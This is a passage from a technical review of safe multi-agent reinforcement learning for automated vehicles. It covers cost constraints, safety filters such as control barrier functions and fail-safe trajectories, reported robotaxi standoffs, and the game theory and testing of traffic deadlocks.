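A policy can also meet a limit on the average while being extremely dangerous in one situation. Suppose 1% of drives include a left turn with a blocked view, and the policy crashes in half of those turns but nowhere else. Its overall collision rate is 0.5%, which meets a limit of 1%.

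A limit on tail risk applies to the worst outcomes, usually measured by conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost in, say, the worst 5% of drives. If one policy has a cost of 1 in every drive and another has a cost of 20 in five drives out of 100 and 0 in the rest, both average 1, but their CVaRs are 1 and 20. A tail limit of 5 therefore rejects only the second policy. *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) applied risk-sensitive training to simulated unprotected turns and merges.

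A tail limit still applies to an average. If a policy crashes in one drive out of 1,000, the collision rate within the worst 5% of drives is only 2%. Estimating that rate also requires enough samples to include the rare crash.

The strictest option is to require a safety margin m of zero or more at every step:

m(s_t) ≥ 0 for every t

Because this condition applies separately to every state, Zhang and colleagues train a second network to produce a multiplier λ(s) for each state. They explain that a single multiplier tends to make a policy too cautious in safe places and leave it unsafe in dangerous ones. But the multiplier network can penalize safe states near a hazard, or stop penalizing a hazard that the policy no longer visits.

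| Limit on | Condition | What a policy can still do while meeting it |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | J_C ≤ d | Crash often in an uncommon situation |
| Tail cost | CVaR ≤ d | Crash occasionally, if the average over the worst drives is low enough |
| Every step | m(s_t) ≥ 0 | Nothing that breaks the constraint, if the condition really holds in every state |

The last row depends on a condition that training cannot check, because training visits only some of the possible states. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method converges to a policy that meets the constraint, but they assume that the networks can represent the required functions exactly, that return is concave in the policy, and that risk is convex in it. Neural driving policies generally do not satisfy these assumptions.

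### Who pays for a shared near-miss?

When several cars are learning, their designers must also decide which ones to penalize for a dangerous situation. Suppose the ego vehicle cuts in front of car B, B brakes, and car C nearly hits B from behind. B and C are in danger, although the ego vehicle caused it.

*Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a simple rule that counts each collision between two agents against both of them. *Heterogeneous Self-Play for Realistic Highway Traffic Simulation* (2026) instead assigns fault based on the cars' relative positions. If C hit B here, neither rule would count the collision against the ego vehicle.

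Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, divide the cost according to influence. The software calculates how strongly each agent's action affected the worst safety margin of the episode, z_i, and charges agent i

c_i = N Δc · z_i / (z₁ + … + z_N)

where N is the number of agents and Δc is the new cost. If three cars have influences of 6, 3 and 1 and the cost is 1, they pay 1.8, 0.9 and 0.3, which still averages 1. The weakness is that z_i measures the size of an influence and not its direction. If B's hard braking prevented a worse outcome, B could pay a large share for doing the right thing.

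The tests covered robots carrying a load, connected navigation and traffic control, rather than individual cars. In the traffic task, agents controlled how many vehicles entered a shared central area. Two standard constrained methods prevented overloading but completed only 43% and 48% as many trips as an unconstrained method. SafeDiSTL completed 71% as many and reduced overloading by a similar amount. However, its constraint did not guarantee safety, and robots carrying a load past one obstacle still hit it in 18% of episodes.

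*CARGO* (Teng, Li and Huang, 2026) studies cars merging onto a motorway. Its method predicts the risk from a car's actual action and from a safer alternative, and holds the car responsible only for the difference. This comparison uses tail risk, calculated as the average of the worst two of eight predicted outcomes. Eight samples would usually miss a one-in-a-thousand outcome. The overall safety limit still applies to expected cost.

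The test traffic was half automated cars and half simulated human drivers, with 300 test episodes at each density. CARGO builds on MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, and the table compares the two. An episode succeeds if every car that starts on the slip road merges and nobody crashes. The last column is the share of decision steps with a time to collision below the safety threshold.

| Traffic | Method | Crashed | Succeeded | Neither | Too close |
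|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | MAPPO | 10.7% | 78.7% | 10.7% | 1.7% |
| Light | CARGO | 2.0% | 88.0% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| Medium | MAPPO | 13.3% | 48.3% | 38.3% | 3.1% |
| Medium | CARGO | 2.7% | 50.7% | 46.7% | 1.4% |
| Dense | MAPPO | 11.0% | 12.3% | 76.7% | 2.9% |
| Dense | CARGO | 4.7% | 31.0% | 64.3% | 2.4% |

CARGO reduced crashes considerably, but in dense traffic it still crashed in about one in 21 episodes, and almost two thirds of episodes ended with neither a crash nor a completed merge. In light traffic, it had barely fewer crashes than the best rival, six against seven.

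When Teng and colleagues divided responsibility equally, average speed in dense traffic fell from 22.0 to 13.9 m/s and the success rate fell from 31% to 13%. The crash rate rose slightly, from 4.7% to 6.7%, so slowing everyone down did not make the merge safer. When they replaced CARGO's constraint method with a standard Lagrangian one in light traffic, the crash rate rose from 2.0% to 22.7%, about twice that of plain MAPPO. Better tuning might have helped, but adding a safety limit to the objective does not necessarily reduce crashes.

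### When caution encourages aggression

Even if every car's reward includes the right share of the collision penalty, one car's caution can increase the reward another expects from taking risks. Suppose the ego vehicle can push in front of B, which causes a collision whenever B fails to brake, and B brakes 90% of the time. The collision risk is 10%, above the 6.7% threshold from the first example, so the ego vehicle waits.

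To improve safety, an engineer now doubles the collision penalty for all cars. The ego vehicle's threshold falls to 4.3%, but B also brakes more often, 97% of the time. The collision risk of pushing in is now 3%, so the ego vehicle starts doing it, and the collision rate in this situation rises from zero to 3%.

The numbers are invented, but self-play creates the conditions for this because every update also changes the partners. The same problem arises on shared roads, where a policy that learned to push in among drivers who brake 97% of the time will have five times as many collisions if another maker's cars brake only 85% of the time.

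### Rewards based on barrier conditions

The reward can also score how an action affects the safety margin, well before anything goes wrong. Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, a study from May 2026, did this using control barrier functions, which limit how fast a safety margin may shrink. The barrier condition gives a number, ψ, that is zero or more when the cars' chosen actions respect the limit. The safety reward is then

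- 0 if ψ ≥ 0
- ψ / ψ_th if ψ is between −ψ_th and 0
- −1 if ψ is lower still

where ψ_th is a threshold chosen by the engineer. The software averages the result over the other cars and combines it with similar scores for the two road edges.

The researchers compared the barrier reward with two simpler rewards in a simulated four-way intersection. One penalised short distances between cars, even when the cars were moving apart. The other penalised a short time to collision, calculated assuming the cars kept their current speed, so it gave no immediate credit for starting to brake. The barrier reward accounts for both cars' actions.

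In each 60-second test, the cars scored +1 for every exit reached and −1 for every collision, with a small deduction for uncomfortable driving.

| Safety reward | Settings tested | Mean score | Best score | Standard deviation across settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier condition | 9 | 7.2 | 8.5 | 1.1 |
| Time to collision | 20 | −2.3 | 7.7 | 3.7 |
| Distance | 24 | −2.8 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

The barrier reward's main benefit seems to be easier tuning. With its best settings, the time-to-collision reward performed almost as well, but many of its other settings did badly. The averages depend partly on which settings the researchers chose, and the two simpler rewards each had two thresholds to tune, while the barrier reward had one.

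Xu and Alrifaee also calculated how much a safety filter would have needed to correct each method's best policy. By their measure, the correction was 1.3% for the barrier reward, 1.9% for time to collision and 10.0% for distance. The barrier reward therefore reduced the correction needed but did not remove the need for a filter.

The evidence comes only from small simulated cars with a top speed of 1 m/s, all sharing their positions and speeds by radio. The score also offsets collisions against completed journeys, so a score of 8.5 does not show how often cars collided. A policy could score about that with nine completed journeys and no collisions, or with 12 completed journeys and three collisions.

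### Keeping some rules outside training

Training can make collisions and close encounters less frequent and teach a car to leave itself more options. But it cannot rule out a collision in a situation that did not come up in training, because rewards and multipliers change only the network's weights, and nothing in the finished policy checks whether the next action meets the constraint.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2016 and proposed splitting the planner in two. A learned policy chooses a target speed, a position in the road and whether to go before or after each nearby car. A conventional optimiser then finds a trajectory that fits those choices, subject to hard constraints that no reward can outweigh. The policy cannot override these constraints, but the constraints still rely on predicted paths for the other cars, which can be wrong.

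*Beyond Conservative Automated Driving in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (2026) combined reinforcement learning with an optimiser that handles constraints, and tested the result at simulated junctions without traffic lights. The combined planner had 21% fewer collisions than the optimiser alone and did better than reinforcement learning alone, but it did not eliminate collisions.

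## Can a filter stop unsafe actions while the car is driving?

A trained policy does not check its own actions against the safety constraints, so a safety filter does this at every step. The filter tests the action the policy proposes and changes it if it violates a constraint. The policy can be any neural network, because the safety claim depends on the filter and its model of the car and the traffic.

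### Forbid, replace or adjust

Suppose one car is following another. The rear car's policy gives a 20% probability to braking gently, 30% to holding its speed and 50% to accelerating at 2 m/s². The gap is so short that any acceleration above 0.5 m/s² would be unsafe.

Action masking forbids the unsafe option before the policy chooses. The software removes it and rescales the remaining probabilities, so the car brakes gently with a probability of 40% and holds its speed with a probability of 60%. Action replacement lets the policy choose first, then swaps an unsafe choice for another action, usually the start of a backup manoeuvre such as braking to a stop. Action projection moves the choice to the nearest safe action, which here is an acceleration of 0.5 m/s². In symbols, it picks the safe action u that minimises

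‖u − u_policy‖²

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts 47 studies by whether they use masking, replacement or projection. Masking requires the software to work out a large part of the set of safe actions at every step, which can be slow. Replacement needs only one safe action, but it can trigger an emergency stop when the car would have been going only slightly too fast. Projection usually changes the action least, though the software has to solve an optimisation problem each time.

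They also tested all three methods on a simulated pendulum and drone, and each method kept both systems safe. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms, and training improved further when the policy lost some reward each time the filter intervened. This ranking may not hold for driving.

All three methods need a model that covers every relevant way the car and its surroundings might behave. The filter may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

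### Shields

In 2018, Alshiekh and colleagues published one of the earliest replacement methods, known as a safety shield. Engineers write the safety rule in temporal logic and supply a simplified model of the surroundings. Before the car drives, the software computes which actions are safe in each state. On the road, the policy ranks its preferred actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

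This kind of filter, called a shield, works only when the number of states is small. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), the shield for two cars at a junction divides 100 metres of road into 51 positions for each car. That gives 2,601 combinations of positions for two cars and 132,651 for three, before counting their speeds.

A classical shield also needs its model in advance. *RECREG* (2026) instead estimates the model, or the risk itself, from data, but its guarantee is statistical. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) takes a similar approach and lets the policy act only if a backup controller could recover with high probability.

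The proof adds up the risks of all the steps. At ten decisions a second, an hour of driving has 36,000 steps. To keep the total risk below one in a million per hour, the risk at each step would have to be below about three in 100 billion. It would be very hard to confirm from driving data that a learned model is that accurate.

### Keeping an escape route

A predictive safety filter searches for a sequence of actions that starts as close as possible to the policy's choice, meets the constraints at every step, and ends in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still. If the search fails at the next step, the car follows the rest of the previous sequence.

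This gives the filter recursive feasibility, meaning that a safe action now always leaves a safe action for the next step. Without it, a filter can approve one harmless-looking action after another until no safe action is left.

Traffic complicates this, because a safe place to stop may become unsafe once another car heads towards it. Krasowski and colleagues knew of no straightforward way to include moving obstacles and keep the guarantee. For filters that learn their constraints from recorded driving, Hu and colleagues also note that the recordings contain no examples of safe driving from unfamiliar states, which makes recursive feasibility difficult to prove there.

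Fail-safe trajectories deal with moving traffic by using reachable sets. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, aimed for what they call legal safety, meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users follow the traffic rules. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the steps:

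1. The planner proposes a comfortable trajectory based on what the other road users will most likely do.
2. The software calculates everywhere they could lawfully be, and finds the last moment on the trajectory at which the ego vehicle could still escape by braking or swerving.
3. It adds a fail-safe trajectory that starts at that moment and ends in a state where the car can remain safe.
4. If this succeeds, the car may follow the new plan. If not, the car continues with the last plan that passed, including its fail-safe ending.

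The car starts at a standstill, where remaining stopped is safe. After that, it always has either a newly checked plan or an older one that is still valid.

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 test drives in a BMW. In one experiment, they used a planner designed to pick random speeds and swerve from side to side. The BMW accelerated to about 10 m/s towards a foam car. The fail-safe trajectory took over after seven seconds and stopped the BMW just in front of the foam car.

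To find out how often the method would intervene in ordinary traffic, they recorded a person driving the BMW along a 17 km route near Munich and ran the software on the recordings afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed. The researchers examined each one and judged 47 to be justified:

| Justified interventions | Number | Unjustified interventions | Number |
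|---|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the car ahead | 26 | Software lacked the right-of-way rules | 33 |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Numerical solver failed | 14 |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Another car left the mapped area | 7 |

The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and reduced the car's speed by about 30%. More complete maps and a better solver could prevent many of these errors. The software did not control the car on this route, so the study cannot show how drivers behind would have responded to the unexpected braking.

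Later systems make fail-safe trajectories part of choosing a behaviour. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024) requires each driving behaviour, such as following a lane, to supply a fail-safe trajectory along with its normal plan. *SanDRA* checks a language model's suggested actions in order and takes the first one that passes, while calculating fail-safe solutions.

### Limiting how fast a margin can shrink

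Switching to a fail-safe trajectory can be abrupt. Filters based on control barrier functions (CBFs) use projection instead, so they can correct the policy gradually as the safety margin shrinks.

Let h_k be the safety margin at step k, such as the gap to a stationary car. Suppose the margin may lose at most a fraction λ of its value at each step:

h_{k+1} ≥ (1 − λ)h_k

Applying this k times gives

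h_k ≥ (1 − λ)^k h_0

If the margin starts at zero or more and λ is between 0 and 1, the right-hand side is never negative, so the car stays safe. This inequality is the discrete-time CBF condition. The filter looks for an action that satisfies it and is as close as possible to the policy's choice.

However, there may be no action that satisfies the condition. Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a stationary car at 14 m/s (50 km/h), the filter acts every 0.1 seconds and λ is 0.2. The condition allows the vehicle to travel its 1.4 metres per step as long as that is no more than 20% of the gap, so it first requires braking when the gap is seven metres. But with braking of 6 m/s², the ego vehicle needs 14² / (2 × 6) = 16.3 metres to stop.

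When the gap is seven metres, the condition still permits the car to move forward 1.4 metres, which reduces the gap to 5.6 metres. In the next step, the car may move only 1.12 metres, so its speed has to fall to 11.2 m/s, but full braking reduces it to only 13.4 m/s in 0.1 seconds. At that point, no action satisfies the condition. Even full braking from seven metres leads to a collision at about 10.6 m/s (38 km/h).

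A smaller λ makes the car brake earlier. With λ = 0.04, it starts braking at 35 metres, and the required braking stays just within 6 m/s². But 35 metres is more than twice the stopping distance, so the car would be too cautious in dense traffic. The same value would also fail at a higher speed, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed and the condition does not account for this.

### Looking ahead until every car has stopped

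In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) corrected this flaw with a backup-horizon CBF. It limits how fast the car may use up its ability to stop safely, instead of how fast the current gap may shrink.

At each step, the software predicts what would happen if every car braked as hard as possible while steering along its route. It follows this prediction until all the cars have stopped and records the smallest margin along the way. This is the backup value, B. The filter requires B to be at least zero, and to shrink no faster than

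B_{k+1} ≥ (1 − λ)B_k

In the example, B is roughly the gap minus the 16.3-metre stopping distance. With λ = 0.5, the value the researchers chose for their main tests, the filter starts to slow the car when B is about 2.8 metres, at a gap of about 19 metres. It therefore acts before the car needs to brake fully, but later than the one-step condition with λ = 0.04.

The proof that the filter never runs out of options has three parts:

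1. Suppose B is zero or more now. If every car brakes, they all move exactly as predicted, so the next prediction is the remainder of the current one. Its smallest margin cannot be lower, so braking always satisfies the condition.
2. If the cars take any other actions that satisfy the condition, B is still zero or more at the next step, and the first part applies again.
3. The cars' next positions already belong to the current prediction, so they are safe too.

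By induction, the cars stay safe and always have a permitted action. Braking also satisfies the constraints for lane edges and all other cars at once, so these constraints never conflict.

### Sharing the room between two cars

Neither car in a pair can satisfy the condition alone, because the other also affects the gap. The method therefore divides the permitted change between the two cars. Each car broadcasts its state and route once per step, and both calculate the same two braking predictions.

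Suppose the predictions bring the cars within 2.1 metres of each other, and the required clearance is 10 centimetres. B is then two metres, and with λ = 0.5 the cars may together use up one metre of it at that moment of the prediction. The formula for car i's share is

(f_i + 4.6) / (f_i + f_j + 9.2)

where f_i is how many metres car j lies ahead of car i, or zero if it is not ahead. If a car is following 20 metres behind another, measured between their centres, it may use 84 centimetres and the front car 16. The rear car gets more because it is the one approaching.

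The proof holds for any two shares that add up to 100%, but both cars must measure their movement along the same line, which they calculate from the broadcasts. An earlier method gives each car a 50% share and measures each car's distance from the other's predicted position. That method can fail when both cars depart from their predictions, because the effects of the two departures do not simply add up.

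If one car needs more than its fixed share, the filter may reject two actions that would be safe together, even when the other car needs less than its share. However, fixed shares mean the cars don't have to negotiate every action.

### What happened in the experiments

The tests used simulated maps of a roundabout and a junction in Aachen, Germany, with 16 cars on the roundabout and 12 at the junction. Xu and colleagues first used the new condition as a training reward, without a filter. They trained ten policies with each of three safety rewards. The table shows collisions per kilometre, counting contact with lane edges as well as other cars.

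| Safety reward | Familiar map | Unseen map |
|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.86 | 1.27 |
| One-step barrier | 0.71 | 1.61 |
| Backup horizon | 0.05 | 0.59 |

The backup-horizon reward worked far better than the others on familiar maps. But its policies had about 12 times as many collisions on unseen maps as on familiar ones, so the reward alone did not make them safe there.

For the filter test, the researchers chose ten partly trained policies that collided often. Each policy drove three one-minute runs on each of two maps, one familiar and one unseen, giving 60 runs per filter. The table combines the results from both maps. Its third column counts the runs in which B became negative, which means the filter lost its guarantee.

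| Filter | Collisions per km | Runs that lost the guarantee | Switches to full braking per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 60 | – |
| One-step condition, otherwise the same design | 0.61 | 60 | – |
| Best one-step filter from earlier research | 0.25 | 60 | – |
| Earlier backup CBF | 0 | 14 | 3.3 |
| Backup horizon with half shares | 0 | 4 | 4.7 |
| Replacement with full braking | 0 | 0 | 65.7 |
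| One central filter for all cars | 0 | 0 | 7.4 |
| Backup horizon | 0 | 0 | 3.3 |

Every collision under the one-step filters followed a step in which no action satisfied the condition. The researchers had tuned λ for every filter, so a poor choice of λ is unlikely to explain the result. The new filter avoided collisions mainly because it looks ahead to a standstill. A version with a rougher outline of each car also avoided every collision, although it switched to full braking about twice as often.

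The replacement filter was equally safe, but each car switched to full braking about once every 1.5 seconds of driving, compared with once every 30 seconds with the backup-horizon filter. Traffic flow was still almost the same with the two filters, at 1.18 and 1.20 cars per second. The clearest advantage of projection in this test was therefore less emergency braking.

The new filter took 12.6 milliseconds per step. In a separate test with up to 50 cars, its average computing time stayed below 10 milliseconds. The central filter became too slow at 20 cars because its calculations took longer than the 100 milliseconds between steps.

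Next, the researchers continued training the unsafe policies with the filter switched on and reduced the reward whenever the filter changed an action. No collisions occurred during this training, compared with 2.29 per kilometre for policies trained on the time-to-collision reward without a filter.

Without the filter, the policies had 0.04 collisions per kilometre after this extra training, down from 0.89 before it, because they had learned to propose safer actions. But that is still one collision every 25 km on average, so the filter needs to stay on. With the filter on, the policies had no collisions, and it changed 6.1% of their actions, down from 13.7%.

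### Replacing the drivers on a recorded roundabout

The last experiment used recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles that covered 115 km at the Aachen roundabout. The researchers replaced every driver with a filtered policy. Each vehicle entered at its recorded time and speed and followed its recorded route.

| | Human drivers | Filtered policies |
|---|---|---|
| Median travel time | 12.0 s | 10.3 s |
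| Stopped before entering the roundabout | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| Typical jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) | 0.94 m/s³ | 3.66 m/s³ |

There were no collisions, every vehicle reached its destination, and B never became negative. But the ride was much less smooth, because neither the reward nor the filter penalised jerk.

About 90% of the time saved came before the merge. Human drivers had an even chance of entering ahead of a circulating car when it was 3.89 seconds away, compared with 1.39 seconds for the policies. In one case, a policy pulled out in front of a car travelling at 8.8 m/s, which had to slow to about 3 m/s. The human driver had waited 5.4 seconds at the same point.

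The filter allowed this because it only checks that both cars can avoid a collision and has no rule about right of way. A person in the circulating car might brake late, sound the horn or refuse to give way, so the experiment does not show that an automated car could enter such a gap in front of a human driver. The researchers also left out periods with pedestrians or cyclists.

### Does the guarantee survive on a real road?

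The proof assumes that the real car moves exactly as the model predicts. If the model uses a braking rate of 6 m/s² but a wet road allows only 5 m/s², a car that relies on stopping in 16.3 metres will hit the obstacle at about 5.7 m/s. The proof also covers only the moments when the filter acts, ten times a second, and not the car's movement in between.

Experiments with lorries show that such differences matter. In the simulations in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), a lorry avoided a crash but violated its safety margin because its controller did not account for drag, delays and engine response. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (2022) describes tests with a real lorry, whose acceleration also differed from the command. Both papers use a more robust form of the condition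 that allows for these disturbances.

Engineers can also enlarge the predicted outline of every obstacle, which restores a safety guarantee if sensing and steering errors stay within the assumed limit.

The traffic must also start in a state from which braking can prevent every collision, and this must remain true when another car appears. If a stationary car comes into view ten metres ahead of an ego vehicle travelling at 14 m/s, B is already negative. The proof no longer applies, although full braking would still reduce the impact. Pek and Althoff meet the condition at the beginning of a journey by starting from a standstill. To meet it when cars may be hidden, the planner must slow the vehicle before it reaches the area it cannot see.

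**The assumption that other drivers will cooperate is the hardest to meet in mixed traffic.** The prediction assumes that a circulating car travelling at 8.8 m/s can stop within about 6.5 metres. A human driver who takes a second to react needs about 15 metres. A driver who never brakes may hit an ego vehicle that relied on the shorter distance.

Even automated cars from different makers may not cooperate as the proof requires. They would need to predict the same backup manoeuvres, use the same λ and take shares that add up to no more than 100%. If two makers each gave their own cars a 60% share, the proof would no longer hold.

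A filter can instead allow for everything an uncooperative driver might do. The fail-safe method covers all lawful behaviour, and the shield in *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* allows for any braking or acceleration by the other car. Both leave the ego vehicle less room than the cooperative filter. *Mixed Traffic* (2025) applies CBFs to junctions shared with human drivers. Its safety guarantees are intended to hold for both autonomous and human-driven vehicles, but the tests were simulations.

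Zheng and colleagues suggest combining a filter with a contingency planner. Such a planner has a response ready before the other driver's intention becomes clear, so the filter should have to make fewer sudden interventions.

Finally, every message must arrive without delay. At 14 m/s, a car moves 1.4 metres in 0.1 seconds, which is 14 times the filter's 10-centimetre clearance. If one car uses an old position and the other a new one, they may also calculate different shares of the available space.

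A missing message may be easier to handle than a late one that goes unnoticed. A car needs no information about the others to brake, and the proof allows any car to brake at any time. A car that knows it has missed a message could therefore brake and stay safe, provided the others keep to their shares. Xu and colleagues did not test this, and frequent braking could hold up traffic.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* describes a shield that handles delayed observations by preparing for the worst the other car could have done since its last known position. The shield avoided every collision in driving-simulator tests, but it intervened for longer as the delay grew. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes the same kind of shield also intervening earlier, often to guard against behaviour that never happened.

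*Decentralized Merging Control of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Deshpande and Jankovic, 2025) presents a method that uses repeated prediction and correction to settle disagreements between connected cars during a merge. In simulation, the method was more robust than a central controller and gave better traffic flow than merging in order of arrival. It still depends on cars that can and do negotiate with each other.

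### Learning the barrier itself

The backup-horizon filter calculates its barrier from a known model of each car. This is hard when the model is complicated, so some researchers train a neural network to represent the barrier.

*GCBF+* (Zhang, So and colleagues, 2024) treats each robot as a point in a graph, connected to its neighbours. One network estimates the barrier from these connections and from lidar measurements of obstacles, while another learns to choose actions. Training rewards safety and progress towards the goal, and looks ahead to account for the motors' limits. Each robot needs only local information, so engineers can add more robots without retraining the networks.

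The method scales well. The researchers trained it with eight robots and tested it in simulation with 1,024, where its results were up to 40% better than those of leading reinforcement learning methods. Its success rate exceeded 95% in crowded two-dimensional scenes, but only 55% in complex environments with more realistic robot dynamics. They also tested it on small real drones, but not on cars.

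Zhang and colleagues prove that one valid barrier can protect any number of robots. However, training produces only a candidate barrier, and the proof applies only if the candidate satisfies the condition in every relevant state. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2025) therefore describes learned barriers as encouraging safety only heuristically. The backup-horizon filter avoids this gap because it calculates its barrier and checks each action exactly, though only within its own model.

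Learned barriers also need to account for whether neighbours will cooperate in avoiding a collision. Zhang and colleagues note that an earlier method did not distinguish the robots it controlled from other obstacles. Treating every neighbour as uncooperative made the robots too cautious, while treating an obstacle as cooperative could cause a collision. GCBF+ makes the distinction, but robots using it can still deadlock when obstacles are present, so *Generalizable Multi-Agent Planning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications via Diffusion* (2026) used it only to keep robots apart from one another.

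## Why do cautious automated cars still block or hit each other?

A safety filter can nearly always fall back on braking, so two cars with such filters can satisfy every constraint while stopped nose to nose, blocking the street. Driverless cars have ended up in similar positions on public roads, though the public record rarely shows why.

### What happened in San Francisco and Austin

On 6 December 2025, three driverless Waymos blocked a dead-end street in San Francisco. According to KTVU's *Waymo standoff in San Francisco goes viral, company responds*, Waymo confirmed that two of them had made "minor contact at low speed" during a multi-point turn and that nobody was inside. The third was coming downhill and could not get past. A Waymo employee arrives in a second clip, according to KGO-TV's *3 Waymo self-driving cars in 'standoff' cause traffic jam in San Francisco* (2025). InsideEVs reports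 that in this clip someone who appeared to be a technician got into one car and moved it, which let another start driving.

A resident called the incident a "standoff." The video shows only the aftermath of the contact, so it doesn't show which car moved into the other. Waymo did not explain in its statement why the cars then stayed put. Each may have been waiting for the other to move, or each may have detected a collision and stopped until a person could check it. An AI expert quoted in California Insider's *Waymo Vehicle ‘Standoff’ in San Francisco Street Exposes a Weakness* blamed excessive caution in tight spaces. That is plausible, but only the cars' logs could confirm it.

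The evidence from Austin is more limited. The three-way meeting that Herger reported in October 2026 took place on a narrow street with parked cars on both sides, according to 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a user-uploaded article on a Chinese news site. A Waymo and a Zoox met while travelling in opposite directions, and a Tesla Cybercab got caught up in it. The person filming said the Waymo kept edging forward while the Cybercab backed up and advanced several times without clearing the way. The article calls this a deadlock between the companies' algorithms. It includes no comment from the three companies and does not report how the meeting ended or whether remote staff were already involved.

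A second Austin incident may have had a simpler cause, an ordinary driving error. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) relays a Cybercab passenger's account that a Waymo turned right into the wrong lane and stopped facing the Cybercab, while another Waymo came up behind it. The passenger's photos show where the cars ended up but not the turn.

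### Two good outcomes and no agreed choice

Suppose cars A and B meet between two rows of parked cars, and each could reverse into a gap behind it. The table shows the seconds each car loses, with A's loss first. The numbers are invented.

| | B goes | B gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 45, 45 | 5, 15 |
| **A gives way** | 15, 5 | 25, 25 |

If both cars on the narrow street go, they meet in the middle and have to back out. If both give way, they reverse and have to start again. The other two outcomes, in which one car goes and the other gives way, are Nash equilibria. The left turn had a similar structure, but there the law requires the turning car to wait. On a narrow street, there may be no rule that both cars apply in the same way.

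Identical software can make this worse, because two copies of a deterministic policy in mirror-image positions take the same action. The cars can reach only the top-left and bottom-right cells, but both good outcomes require them to act differently. After both reverse, the scene still looks the same from each side, so both go forward again, and the cycle can continue indefinitely.

Two cars running the same cautious planner may block each other even though real streets are never perfectly symmetrical. If each car goes only when the other is clearly giving way, both will wait even when one is slightly closer to a gap. Cars from different makers don't mirror each other in this way, but they can still clash, because one maker may expect the car nearer the gap to reverse while another expects the car that arrived last to do so.

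Random choice breaks the symmetry. Suppose that in each four-second round, each car independently goes with probability p and otherwise gives way. The meeting is over when exactly one of them goes, which has a probability of

s = 2p(1 − p)

The chance that the cars are still stuck after n rounds is (1 − s)ⁿ, and they need 1/s rounds on average. With p = 50%, the average is two rounds, and the chance that they are still stuck after seven rounds (28 seconds) is below 1%.

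| Chance that each car goes | Chance of settling per round | Average time to settle | Average number of times both go at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 8 s | 0.5 |
| 10% | 18% | 22 s | 0.06 |
| 2% | 3.9% | 102 s | 0.01 |

A developer who worries about the last column will choose a small p, which will make the cars block the street for longer. The calculation also assumes that if two cars start forward at once, they will notice and stop before they collide.

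An agreed rule would be better for both cars, including the one that gives way, which would lose only 15 seconds. If each car in the payoff table instead chooses its own probability of going, so that the other gains nothing by switching, both go 40% of the time and each loses 21 seconds on average in a single round.

### When waiting becomes a deadlock

A car that has stopped is not necessarily in a deadlock. To tell the difference, researchers draw a wait-for graph, in which each car is a point and an arrow from car i to car j means that i has stopped and is waiting for j to move. The cars are in deadlock if the arrows form a closed loop:

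1 → 2 → … → k → 1

In a queue at a red light, each car waits for the one ahead and the front car waits for the signal. No loop of cars is waiting for each other, so the queue clears by itself. A car that has stopped without waiting for anything has stalled, which is a different fault from a loop and needs a different remedy.

In the second Austin incident, the Cybercab and the Waymo facing it would form a loop of two, each waiting for the other. The Waymo behind was outside the loop but left the Cybercab no room to reverse, so the Waymo facing it would have had to back up. In San Francisco, the downhill car was waiting for the two that had touched. Better negotiation could have freed those two if they were waiting for each other, but not if they were waiting for a technician.

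### Searching for deadlocks in simulation

Random traffic produces few deadlocks, because a deadlock requires several cars to reach the same place at about the same time. *STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches for scenes where this happens. The tool simulates a scene with up to about six automated cars and scores it by how often their paths cross and how close together in time they reach the crossing points. It then changes the scene and keeps the versions with more conflict. For example, if one car reaches a crossing point six seconds after another, the tool starts the late car three seconds earlier and the early one three seconds later.

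The tests covered a crossroads, a T-junction, a roundabout and a motorway merge. All the cars in a scene ran the same driving system, either Roach, which learned to drive by reinforcement learning, or OpenCDA, which has separate modules and lets cars communicate and cooperate. The cars received perfect information about their surroundings, so perception errors did not cause the deadlocks.

The software flagged a possible deadlock when a loop of cars had been stationary for about five seconds, and people then reviewed the recordings. DoppelTest is an earlier tool that looks for collisions and other safety violations. Each search had two hours per road layout, and the figures are five-run averages summed over the four layouts.

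| Driving system | Search method | Deadlocks flagged | Confirmed by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | DoppelTest | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Random | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | DoppelTest | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

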